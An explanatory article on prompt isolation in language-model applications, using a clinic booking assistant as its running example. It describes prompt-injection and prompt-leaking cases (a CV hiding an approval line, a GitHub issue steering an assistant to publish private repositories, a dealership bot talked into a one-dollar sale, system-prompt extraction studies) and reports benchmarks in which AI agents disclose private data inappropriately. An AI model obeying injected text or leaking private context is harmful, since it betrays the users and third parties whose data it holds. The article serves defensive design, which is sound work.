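# Prompt isolation: separating system instructions, private context and user input in language-model applications

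## What prompt isolation separates, and from whom

Prompt isolation is the set of measures that keep apart the different kinds of text an application gives a language model. A language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An application built on one, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool, usually combines the user's question with the developer's instructions, data about the user or the business, and often web pages, documents or emails written by other people. All of this goes into the context (or context window), which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. Without isolation, a sentence in a stranger's email can steer the assistant, and one person's private details can appear in a reply to someone else.

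### How a context comes together

A prompt's contents vary by product, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical list: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs.

A medical clinic's appointment assistant, for example, has a system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) that covers booking, moving and cancelling visits. The prompt also includes a staff rule that the clinic holds back two slots each morning for urgent cases, which only reception may release and patients should not hear about. For each conversation, the application looks up a patient's record and adds it. In this example, the record is Ana Ruiz's, and it lists an appointment with a neurologist on Thursday at 10:40 and a diagnosis of epilepsy. Her record is private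 context, meaning data that the task needs but that only some people may see. The person chatting may be Ana or her brother on her phone. The assistant can also read the clinic's mailbox, which contains an email from an insurer requesting the date of Ana's visit so that the insurer can settle a claim. The email is untrusted text, meaning text that an attacker could have written or altered, because anyone can write to the clinic and sign as an insurer.

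The application keeps these pieces as a list of messages. Each message has a role that labels its source: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (the result of a lookup or some other program). A model cannot take in a list, so a chat template first turns it into a single string. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that the template writes the messages out one after another, usually with special markers that show where each one starts or stops and who is speaking. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, the word fragments that models work with. The markers vary by convention. The guide compares two models based on Mistral-7B, one that puts each user message between an opening and a closing marker and one that puts a role marker before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong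 markers. Many templates end by adding the marker that opens an assistant message. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because it is still only continuing a sequence of tokens.

OpenAI documents a fuller format, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It has five roles, and when instructions conflict, the order of precedence is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes into harmony's developer message. The system message holds such things as the current date.) In one example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model answers, its input is a single string that contains the system message, the developer's instructions and tool definitions, the question, the model's own reasoning, its call to a weather tool and the tool's output. Other formats separate these sources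 less clearly. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) describes a template that puts tool results inside user messages, between a pair of tags. Under such a template, the insurer's email would reach the clinic's model inside a message labelled as the patient's.

These markers don't block the model's access to any of the text. A language model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so when it answers a question about parking, Ana's diagnosis and the staff rule are as available to it as the question. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the input as a single continuous stream of instructions, queries, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) calls role labels "conventions, not architectural separation". Developers can train a model to follow an instruction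 hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above other instructions when they conflict, but the trained model still has access to all of the text.

Developers can use parameterised queries to ensure that a database engine never treats a user's input as a command, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it uses every token only to predict the next one.

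### Commands, entry and exit

Prompt isolation can have any of three goals. Integrity concerns who may give commands, and requires that untrusted text should not determine what the system does. Access concerns what may enter the context. Confidentiality concerns what may leave it, and requires that information should reach only those permitted to have it.

*SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents (models that act through tools), takes its definitions of confidentiality and integrity from two classic computer-security models. Under Bell–LaPadula, the confidentiality model, sensitive data should not flow to unauthorised destinations. Under Biba, the integrity model, low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels text separately for each property, as secret or public for confidentiality and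 as trusted or untrusted for integrity. The clinic's opening hours are public and trusted, and Ana's diagnosis is secret and trusted. The insurer's email is untrusted, and it is also secret because it names Ana as a patient.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate, which decides whether an agent may have a resource but does not control where the information goes afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs an API key, a credential for using an online service, to upload a packaged program. The agent should be given the key, but the key should go only to the upload address, and access control cannot ensure that. Access control can therefore work correctly while confidentiality fails. Similarly, the clinic's assistant should have access to Ana's record, but it may still include her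 diagnosis when it writes to the insurer about the date.

Confidentiality can also fail while integrity holds. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) concerns queries that draw private data out of an agent without tampering with its execution. Ana's brother could do this by accident if he picked up her phone and asked when her next visit is and with whom. He would not be overriding any instruction, and the assistant would be answering as its developer intended.

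The reverse happened in 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, where integrity failed but no secret left the system. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a customer instructed the sales bot to agree with anything he said, and the bot accepted one dollar for a new Tahoe as a legally binding offer. A forged email from an insurer that got Ana's appointment cancelled would be the same kind of failure.

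Access can also fail on its own, which is easy to miss because nothing visible happens. Suppose the clinic's application loads the record of every patient called Ruiz. The model may ignore the extra records, and there may be no attacker, but only the model's behaviour now keeps another patient's diagnosis out of the chat.

Attackers often use one failure to produce another. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2025 case in which a developer had an AI assistant check open issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contained malicious instructions that led the assistant to publish data from the developer's private repositories, so the attacker used a failure of integrity to cause a failure of confidentiality. A defence could have stopped this by keeping the assistant from following the instructions or by blocking the release of the data, which is a reason for builders to work on both.

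### Prompt injection and prompt leaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its author had no authority to give. David C dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. This is indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text somewhere the model will later read it. In direct injection, the attacker types it into the chat.

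Definitions of prompt injection differ slightly. For Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, an injection succeeds when the model carries out a user's task in place of the original one, however harmless the new task. For Ye and colleagues, it succeeds when the model gives low-privilege text the authority of a higher-privilege role. The second definition is more useful to developers. A patient who gets the booking assistant to write a limerick has changed the task, but this isn't an injection under the second definition unless the system prompt ruled out limericks. An email that gets the assistant to cancel Ana's visit is one, because the sender has no authority to cancel it, however reasonable the request sounds.

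Prompt leaking is the disclosure of all or part of the system prompt to someone not meant to see it. Nayan and colleagues count verbatim copies, near copies and paraphrases as leaks, whether the attacker gets them from one reply or pieces them together from several. A patient who learns that the clinic holds back two morning slots has therefore obtained a leak, whatever the wording. Leaking is common when someone deliberately tries to extract the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code into the system prompts of 363 models, with an order never to reveal it, and an AI agent steered by a human researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. Each success shows that a model put a user's request above its instructions at least once, but not that the same model would reveal something as plainly sensitive as a diagnosis.

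Zoppi Serpa and colleagues classify leaking as one outcome of injection. Nayan and colleagues treat the two as separate objectives and argue that success at one does not establish success at the other. Separating them seems right, because a model can disclose a secret without any injection.

### A stricter test than refusal

The strictest definition of keeping a secret is noninterference, which Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of security*, credits to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says that one part of a system does not interfere with a second if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later sees. A secret in a context meets this definition if changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe.

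It can be put in symbols. Let *M*(*p*, *c*) be the probability distribution over a model's replies to prompt *p* when the rest of the context is *c*, and let *c*ₛ be that context with the secret set to the value *s*. Noninterference requires

*M*(*p*, *c*ₛ) = *M*(*p*, *c*ₜ) for every prompt *p* and every two values *s* and *t*.

To isolate Ana's record from a stranger in the chat, the application must give the stranger the same replies with the same probabilities even if the clinic replaces "epilepsy" with "asthma" in the record. If the stranger can time the replies, the timings must match too. Barthe treats integrity as another instance of this policy, with untrusted data in place of the secret and trusted components in place of the stranger.

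A model can refuse to reveal a secret and still leak it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then trained decoders on each model's answers to ordinary, unrelated requests that contained no injection. The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. These are best-case figures for an attacker who knows the secret's length, and two of the eight models leaked no more than chance would predict at four digits or more.

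Full noninterference would also make the clinic's assistant useless. The assistant has to use Ana's record to tell her the time of her visit, and it has to take account of the insurer's email to answer it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and that conservative restrictions can stop them from finishing the job. A workable policy therefore applies noninterference to particular observers, and somebody has to decide which deliberate exceptions, known as declassification, it should allow.

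### Which flows are proper

The best-known account of that question is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law-review article on public surveillance. She argued that information should be gathered and spread in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms of distribution. By "context" she means a social setting such as health care or education, not a context window, and her "integrity" is unrelated to who may give a system commands.

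On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and secrecy as such has no special value. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a norm with five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the transmission principle, meaning the constraint under which it passes. Judging a flow requires all five. It is probably fine for the clinic to tell the insurer the date of Ana's visit, with her consent, to settle a claim. It is not fine for the clinic to send the same date to her employer, or to the insurer for pricing next year's policy, even though only the transmission principle changes in the second case. Nissenbaum also asks whether norms for simple data are enough for what people can infer from it. The clinic has this problem too, since an insurer can guess a good deal from "Thursday at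 10:40, with the neurologist" even though it contains no diagnosis.

Contextual integrity does not supply the norms themselves. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to document retrieval, describes earlier work that derived norms from legislation and later work that surveyed people about which flows they judged appropriate. One risk is adopting the five parameters without the rest of the theory. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reports critics who say that language-model research often does this, for instance by checking only whether "private" information got out. The clinic cannot use a list of sensitive fields to decide whether to answer the insurer.

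Leaving the judgement to the model looks unwise as well. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders gave it to the rightful recipients when it was needed, but also to people who had no claim to it. Because the conversations were simulated, they are weak evidence of how often a real assistant would make this mistake, but the clinic has to worry about the same mistake.

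### Four adversaries

What a builder has to defend depends on who is attacking, and the attackers differ mostly in what they can see.

| Adversary | What they want | What they see or control | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user after the developer's prompt | The hidden instructions, or secrets among them | Writes user messages, reads the replies, and can try again | A patient fishing for the staff-only booking rule |
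| An outsider whose text reaches a user's assistant | Actions in the outsider's interest, or the user's data | Writes an email, page or document; often sees only what the assistant sends out | Someone posing as the insurer to get Ana's diagnosis |
| Another tenant (a customer on the same servers) | The contents of a different customer's prompts | Its own requests, replies and response times | Another business probing for text in the clinic's prompts |
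| An intermediary that handles the request | Any prompt or record that passes through | The full request and reply, if they pass in readable form | A gateway between the clinic and the model's provider |

In Nayan and colleagues' threat model, the adversary is a user trying to extract the prompt. This user is a remote client who can send any query, mix extraction attempts with innocent requests, and revise each attempt based on the last reply or refusal. An attacker who adjusts to a defence in this way is called adaptive. The threat model excludes text that arrives only through documents or tools, leakage through side channels (clues other than a reply's content, such as its timing), and compromised infrastructure. These exclusions are reasonable for their purpose, but they cover much of what the other three adversaries would use, so a product that does well against prying users may have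 no protection against a forged email.

When the attacker is an outsider, the user is the victim. Ana may be chatting in good faith while the false insurer's text is in the same context as her record. The other tenant has no access to that context and has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the faster reply that may come when the provider reuses stored computation for a prompt that begins the same way (a prefix cache).

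An intermediary can read private context most easily. Many applications now reach models through aggregators such as OpenRouter, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe as a single gateway to hundreds of models from many providers. If a gateway handles requests in readable form, its operator can read Ana's record before it reaches the model. The operator doesn't need a prompt injection, and telling the model to keep the record secret doesn't help. The clinic can choose its gateway carefully or leave the diagnosis out of the request.

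## Deciding what may enter the context

If the clinic leaves Ana's diagnosis out of the request, none of the four adversaries can get it from the assistant, the gateway or the provider's servers. Leaving it out also meets the noninterference test, however the model behaves, as long as nothing else in the context depends on the diagnosis. An appointment "with the neurologist", for example, does depend on it.

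The drawback is that the assistant can't use information left out of its context. Someone has to work out beforehand what each task needs, and they may get it wrong. Many assistants instead load everything that might be useful and rely on the model to disclose only what is appropriate.

### What it takes to move an appointment

Suppose Ana writes that she can't make Thursday and would like a slot the following week. The model has to identify which visit she means, find out which times suit her, and call the booking tool to make the change; ordinary code can do the rest.

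| Item | Does the model need it? | What can handle it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and time of the current visit | Yes | |
| Free slots that patients may book | Yes | |
| Doctor's name and speciality | Usually not | The booking tool finds the right calendar from the visit's reference |
| Date of birth, phone number | No | The login page checks who Ana is before the chat starts |
| Diagnosis and medication | No | The records system keeps them |
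| Insurer and claim | No | A separate billing task uses them |
| Staff rule on urgent slots | No | The calendar leaves the two reserved slots out of its results |
| Records of other patients called Ruiz | No | The application looks Ana up by account number |

Moving the staff rule out of the system prompt may help most. While the rule is there, a patient can try to get the model to reveal it. Once the calendar stops returning the reserved slots, the model has no rule to reveal and can't be persuaded to offer those slots. A patient who checks every day might still work out that two slots are missing.

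Sometimes a medical fact does affect when a visit should happen. Ana's neurologist may want to see her early, for a test that works best after little sleep. The model then needs "mornings only", but not the reason. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for workplace assistants that several people share, builds many of its test cases around such pairs of needed and unneeded facts. To schedule a meeting, an assistant may need to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee is seeing a doctor.

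### Credentials stay with the tool

The model doesn't need to read passwords or API keys either. When a model uses a tool, it only writes the tool's name and some arguments, such as the visit's reference and the new time. The application reads that text, takes the credential from a store the model can't reach, sends the request to the booking system, and adds only the result to the context. A coding agent that uploads a package can work the same way, with the upload program holding the key.

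In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to keep credentials and similar secrets out of the system prompt and hold them in systems that the model doesn't access directly. People have found credentials in leaked prompts.

Hiding a key from the model doesn't limit what the model can do with it. If a forged email leads the assistant to cancel Ana's visit, the booking tool will attach the key and cancel it. The clinic can reduce the damage by giving the tool a key with narrow permissions, for example one that can change only the logged-in patient's visits. The tool should also remove the key from its error messages, because an error that repeats the whole request would put the key into the context.

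### Documents filtered by who is asking

Many assistants also search a collection of documents. The application typically cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages closest in meaning, and adds them to the context. Closeness in meaning does not indicate whether the user is allowed to see a passage. If a patient asks about epilepsy and driving, the closest passage may come from a letter about a different patient.

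To prevent this, the application can copy each document's list of permitted readers and store it with every passage from that document. When someone asks a question, the application establishes who they are and searches only the passages they are allowed to read. The search has to use the requester's identity because the application's own account can often read the whole collection, in which case searching under that account would filter out nothing.

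The filter can run before or after the search. If the application fetches the five closest passages and then removes four that the patient may not read, the model receives only one, even if permitted passages further down the list would have answered the question. Filtering first fills all five places with text the patient may see. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026), a paper on the memory of personal agents, describes a system that filters summarised memories before searching them. For one store, a graph of linked facts, it fetches entries first and then drops any it can't verify. A direct lookup in that graph returns "not found" whether an entry is missing or forbidden, so the person asking can't learn that a forbidden entry exists.

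Filtering the finished reply is a weaker substitute for either because, as Liu points out, the model has already processed the forbidden fact by then.

### Memory partitioned by person, task or audience

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. A patient's remark about a seizure can therefore come up months later, in a chat about something else.

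Users have limited control over what enters the context in current products. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika over about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, using two invented people with invented personal details. The memory that users could inspect showed about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed some of the deleted information. In a proof of concept, Gemini put stored attributes into emails to an outside recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. The percentages are rough because the audit used only two profiles. Still, a builder shouldn't count on users to delete personal information later, so it's important to decide early what each conversation may draw on.

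The simplest partition gives each person a separate store, so that information about one patient named Ruiz can't reach another patient with the same name. A builder can also separate stores by task, with one for booking and one for billing, though Ana may have to repeat herself. Liu argues that partitioning by person is too coarse because people belong to several audiences. A tag with Ana's name doesn't show whether she told the clinic something privately or said it in a thread with her brother.

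Liu's alternative is to partition by audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent learned the fact. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the agent records a fact, it tags the fact with the authenticated members of that conversation. If it can't establish who they were, it doesn't store the fact.
2. On each later turn, it reads the current viewers from the messaging channel's metadata. If that information is missing or contradictory, it assumes that anyone could be reading.
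3. It checks each stored fact against the current viewers and admits the fact only if all of them belonged to its original audience.
4. It assembles the prompt from the admitted facts and keeps an exact copy, with a record of why each fact got in.

In symbols, a fact *F* may enter conversation *C* only if

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*),

where *V*(*C*) is the set of current viewers and Aud(*F*) is the fact's audience.

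Suppose Ana mentions a seizure in a private chat with the clinic. Only Ana and the clinic are in that chat, so the agent can't use the fact in a thread that also includes her brother. If she gives her holiday dates in that thread, the agent can use them in her private chat, because everyone in the private chat was also in the thread. In general, removing a viewer from a conversation never reduces what the agent may recall there.

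The rule also limits poisoned memory, which is false or malicious text that someone plants for the agent to store. A planted memory keeps the audience of the conversation it came from, regardless of its content. It can still mislead the people in that audience, including the agent's owner, so the rule protects confidentiality, but other measures are needed to protect integrity.

Liu tested the system on 79 synthetic scenarios, which included prying participants, contradictory participant lists and planted content. No forbidden facts entered the context, the permitted facts did, and all 16 cases with uncertain viewers fell back to public information. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the rule is a fixed membership test, so, as Liu acknowledges, zero leakage follows from its construction. The test can still reveal a programming mistake, such as a route into the prompt that skips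 the check. The comparison system leaks by definition, so its failures also follow from its construction.

The rule also blocks some harmless recall. If Ana and her brother each tell the clinic the same thing privately, the agent still can't mention it in their shared thread. Summaries are also difficult because they may merge facts from several audiences, and the agent can't check each fact separately. Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone except the owner.

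### When the permissions themselves are wrong

Permission filters and audience tags enforce whatever permissions are set. Liu assumes that the channel identifies the participants correctly. If Ana's brother picks up her phone, the channel still lists Ana as the only patient present, and the agent admits into the context everything she is allowed to see.

Permissions are also often broader than anyone intends. Suppose the clinic keeps patients' complaints in a folder that all staff can open. This may do no harm for years, because few people know the folder exists. Once staff have an assistant that searches everything they are allowed to read, a receptionist who asks about a patient's next visit may get a paragraph from a complaint. The filter has worked correctly, so the clinic has to fix the folder's permissions. Permissions can go out of date as well. If the search index copies them once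 a week, a doctor who left on Monday may still be able to search on Friday.

Even accurate permissions specify only who may receive information, not what it may be used for. If the clinic shared the date of Ana's visit in a thread with the insurer for a claim, the audience rule will admit the date again when the insurer is pricing next year's policy.

### Minimising data for each task

An assistant may also have permission to read data that a task doesn't need. Ana's assistant may read her whole record, but it doesn't need to know her medication to book a restaurant table. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the data for each task before any outsider can send the agent a message.

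Their design uses two language models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task *t*, the user's data *U* and a general privacy instruction, and selects a subset *M*(*t*, *U*). The second model talks to the outsider and answers each question *q* from that subset alone. No text from the outsider reaches the minimiser, so even an outsider who completely fools the second model can get only what the minimiser selected.

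The design responds to context hijacking, the researchers' name for a phishing-like attack in which the outsider invents circumstances that would make disclosure reasonable. An assistant that must never reveal a secret can refuse every time, but a personal assistant has to give medical details to a doctor and withhold them from a restaurant. An attacker therefore only has to make the restaurant's request seem to justify sharing them.

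Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with 20 synthetic user profiles of 26 fields each and tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment. An ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single hijacking message. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97%, and the attack had no effect. Language models generated the profiles and the labels for what was appropriate to share. The figures measure agreement with those labels, which may not match what real users want.

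The minimiser will sometimes leave out something the task needs. A doctor's office might ask about exercise habits when the user's request mentioned only an appointment. The second model can't fetch the extra data, so it sends the user a request to approve or refuse that one item. The minimiser is a language model, so its selections aren't guaranteed to be right. It also takes Ana's whole record as input, so an intermediary that handles its requests sees all of it unless the clinic runs the minimiser on its own machines.

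For the clinic's booking task, a fixed list of fields would probably work better. Bagdasarian and colleagues reject such lists because the number of fields and situations keeps growing, and because emails and images don't divide neatly into fields. Their argument is good when applied to a general personal assistant, but weaker for an application with a handful of tasks.

Later systems have applied a similar filter to a model's output. Gupta and colleagues tested two of them, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a filter, the model disclosed 24.8% of the facts it should have left out and gathered 97.0% of the facts the task required. Both filters cut inappropriate disclosures to about 6%, but the share of required facts gathered fell to 74.6% with Privasis and 77.9% with PrivacyChecker. This loss is serious if a scheduling decision depends on one of the missing facts.

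### Admitting everything and trusting the model

Several benchmarks measure how a model behaves when it has more information than it should disclose. In most of them, the model must carry out an ordinary task without revealing anything inappropriate, and nobody attacks the system.

CIMemories, by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), tests how models handle a single user's stored memories. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 10 synthetic people, each with about 147 personal attributes and 49 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. GPT-5 labelled each attribute as appropriate or inappropriate for each task. Mireshghallah and colleagues reported violation rates of up to 69% among the frontier models they tested.

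Violations add up with use, because every new task is another chance to reveal something. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a series of CIMemories tasks. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked about 26% of the attributes at least once. Sharma and colleagues turned the benchmark into dialogues between two agents and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. The models that shared more of the information a task required also shared more unnecessary information.

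In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that work across a person's applications, such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each agent received 117 everyday requests. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to send a colleague a status update, and the to-do list also contains personal errands. The agents leaked private information in 67.9% of cases on average, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half.

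An agent could be good at the task and still leak information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of cases and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 was useful in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the requests, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Goel and Gurevych found their scenarios with a search that favoured cases where other models leaked, so they advise using the rates to compare agents, not to estimate leakage in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest leak rate, did worse when it had to operate the applications itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a result, though that is a small sample.

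PiSAs extends the problem to several users. Its labels for 265 scenarios record which facts suit the task and who may know each one. The researchers tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and told them to put privacy first. When one agent had access to everyone's data, it passed on 36.8% of the inappropriate facts on average across the eight models. When each user had a separate agent with only that user's data, the average fell to 19.0%, but the agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed.

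Shared memory helped agents recover some of those facts but exposed others to the wrong people. Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private store and access to a common one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the required facts, depending on the privacy instructions. However, the rate at which they exposed facts to users who had no right to them rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it. The agents sent each other fewer messages and leaked less in them because they were reading from the common store, so a builder who checked only the messages would have concluded that privacy had improved.

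In the same study's single-agent setup, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of the personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. At the clinic, the model would probably not mention Ana's religion when it moves her visit, but it might well explain that she needs a morning slot because of an epilepsy test. The clinic can avoid this by storing "mornings only" as a separate field.

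Some secrets emerge only when records are combined. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present MemJoin, a benchmark built from 288 synthetic histories. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and later comes across a public directory showing that the code refers to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the sessions reveal who is going to counselling, where and when. The benchmark tests whether the reply states this connection when the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list.

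With six different memory systems, the model stated the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With the complete history in its context, it did so in 22.9%, and with no history it never did. These figures come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but the problem appeared in every other model the researchers tried. A filter that checks records one at a time would miss this problem, because each record would pass. A reply can also reveal a memory without stating it, which is even harder to detect.

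### When the model's judgement helps

Rates like these make a strong case for keeping data out, but filters can remove what the task needs. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supplying memories on *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a memory from one part of life turns up in another. Across seven models, a plain list of all memories led to such leaks in 56.2% of cases. Admitting only memories that closely resembled the question cut leaks to 24.4%, but the rate at which models failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Resemblance is a poor guide to which memories a task needs, since a request to move a visit doesn't look much like a note that says "mornings only".

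Hannoon and colleagues also tried keeping all memories in the context and grouping them under headings such as health, finance and family. When another model could add headings as needed, leaks fell by a modest 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%.

Goel and Gurevych got a larger improvement from instructions. One of the three they tried told the agent to name the recipient and say what that person should receive before writing anything. Averaged across three models, this reduced leakage among attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of replies with all the required information from 63.2% to 86.3%. The other two instructions had similar effects. Focusing the agent on the recipient may simply produce better messages, with less irrelevant material and fewer omissions.

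In the same experiment, a separate model removed private details from the finished drafts. Leakage across all tasks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but usefulness fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and deleted required details along with private ones. Yang and colleagues had better results with a filter that was told what the task permitted. With one memory system, A-Mem, it reduced disclosure from 13.9% of cases to zero and raised task completion from 20.1% to 27.8%. Most of that gain came from tasks that counted as complete only if the reply left out unrelated personal information, so it mostly reflects the drop in disclosure rather than more helpful answers. Masking personal values in the memories also brought disclosure to zero, but task completion fell to 5.2%.

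Instructions were less dependable in MemJoin. A warning about combining records barely changed the disclosure rate with A-Mem (13.9% to 13.2%) but roughly halved it with another system, MemGPT (11.1% to 5.9%). A model may follow a rule about recipients and still not notice that three harmless facts together reveal a sensitive one.

Training can improve a model's judgement further. In *It Takes Two*, a model trained to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate disclosures kept its leaks on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. Other training can make a model's judgement worse. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever information seemed relevant without asking first. None of the examples violated anyone's privacy.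 On PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises inappropriate disclosure, accuracy fell by 70.2% on average relative to the original models. It fell by less than 1.5% for models trained on the same requests but with an assistant that asked before looking things up.

For the clinic, it would be sensible to use code to exclude whatever booking never needs, such as the diagnosis, the insurer and other patients' records, and to let the model judge what remains. A list of permitted fields can't filter a patient's own message, so the model may have to decide whether to repeat part of it to a doctor's office. The clinic would need to test that judgement again after any further training. When Goel and colleagues trained two of the models on real customer-support conversations, accuracy on the privacy test fell by 17% to 19%, while results on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%. A clinic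 might use the same kind of conversations to improve its booking assistant, and it would not detect the loss of privacy accuracy if it ran only the standard safety test.

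## Marking who said what and training the model to rank it

The model receives everything the clinic puts in the context as one string, including the clinic's rules, Ana's messages and the insurer's email. Developers mark where each piece comes from, and model providers train their models to give some sources precedence over others. Both measures depend on the model's behaviour, so they can make wrong replies rarer but can't rule them out.

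### Delimiters and role tags

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a string that a developer places before and after a piece of text to separate it from the rest. The clinic's application might wrap each email in a pair of tags and explain in the system prompt that anything between them comes from outside and has no authority. But senders can type tags too, and if an email contains a closing tag halfway down, the second half appears to be outside the tags. The application can strip such tags from incoming mail, or generate a random delimiter for each request so that the sender can't guess it.

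Role tags are harder to forge because the chat template adds them as special tokens, and a well-built application never turns typed characters into those tokens. Ye and colleagues trace roles back to the practice of getting answers from a model by laying out the prompt like a script, with "User:" and "Assistant:" before the lines. Developers later replaced these words with tags that software inserts. The tags now also have to indicate how far the model should trust each text.

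An unforgeable tag helps only if the model gives it more weight than the text inside it. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested this on 32 model configurations by placing unauthorised instructions in the results of tool calls. On average, the models resisted in 75.4% of cases when the instruction followed the tool's normal content, and in 69.6% when added formatting made it appear to be outside that content, although it was still inside the tool's message.

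Whether a model should treat a text as a request depends on the user's task as well as the text's source. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email in which someone asks when a company will release its next model. The question is information to report if the user wants a summary of new mail, but it is a request if the user wants the assistant to reply, and answering it may break a company rule against sharing project details. The clinic has the same difficulty with the insurer's email, because it can't tell the model to treat all mail purely as data and also expect the model to answer it.

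### An order of precedence

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. Their order put the system message first, the user's message second and tool results last. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as

system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool,

where ≻ means "takes precedence over". The system message here belongs to the model's provider, so the clinic's instructions count as the developer's. Other versions differ slightly. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at NVIDIA, have no developer level and rank the conversation history between the user and the tools.

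OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, give each policy and instruction a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, users and developers can't override the hard rules, which sit at the "root" or "system" level. Many other policies are defaults. For example, a user who asks the model for a roast should generally get one, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. The spec's central clause, quoted in OpenAI's set of 596 prompts for testing the spec, says the assistant must try to follow all applicable system, developer and user instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also excludes certain categories of harmful instruction, whether they come from a user or a developer.

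That clause doesn't list tool results among the sources of instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, lists untrusted data at the bottom of the order, where the model ignores it by default. When two instructions at the same level conflict, an explicit one overrides an implicit one. If that doesn't settle the conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one.

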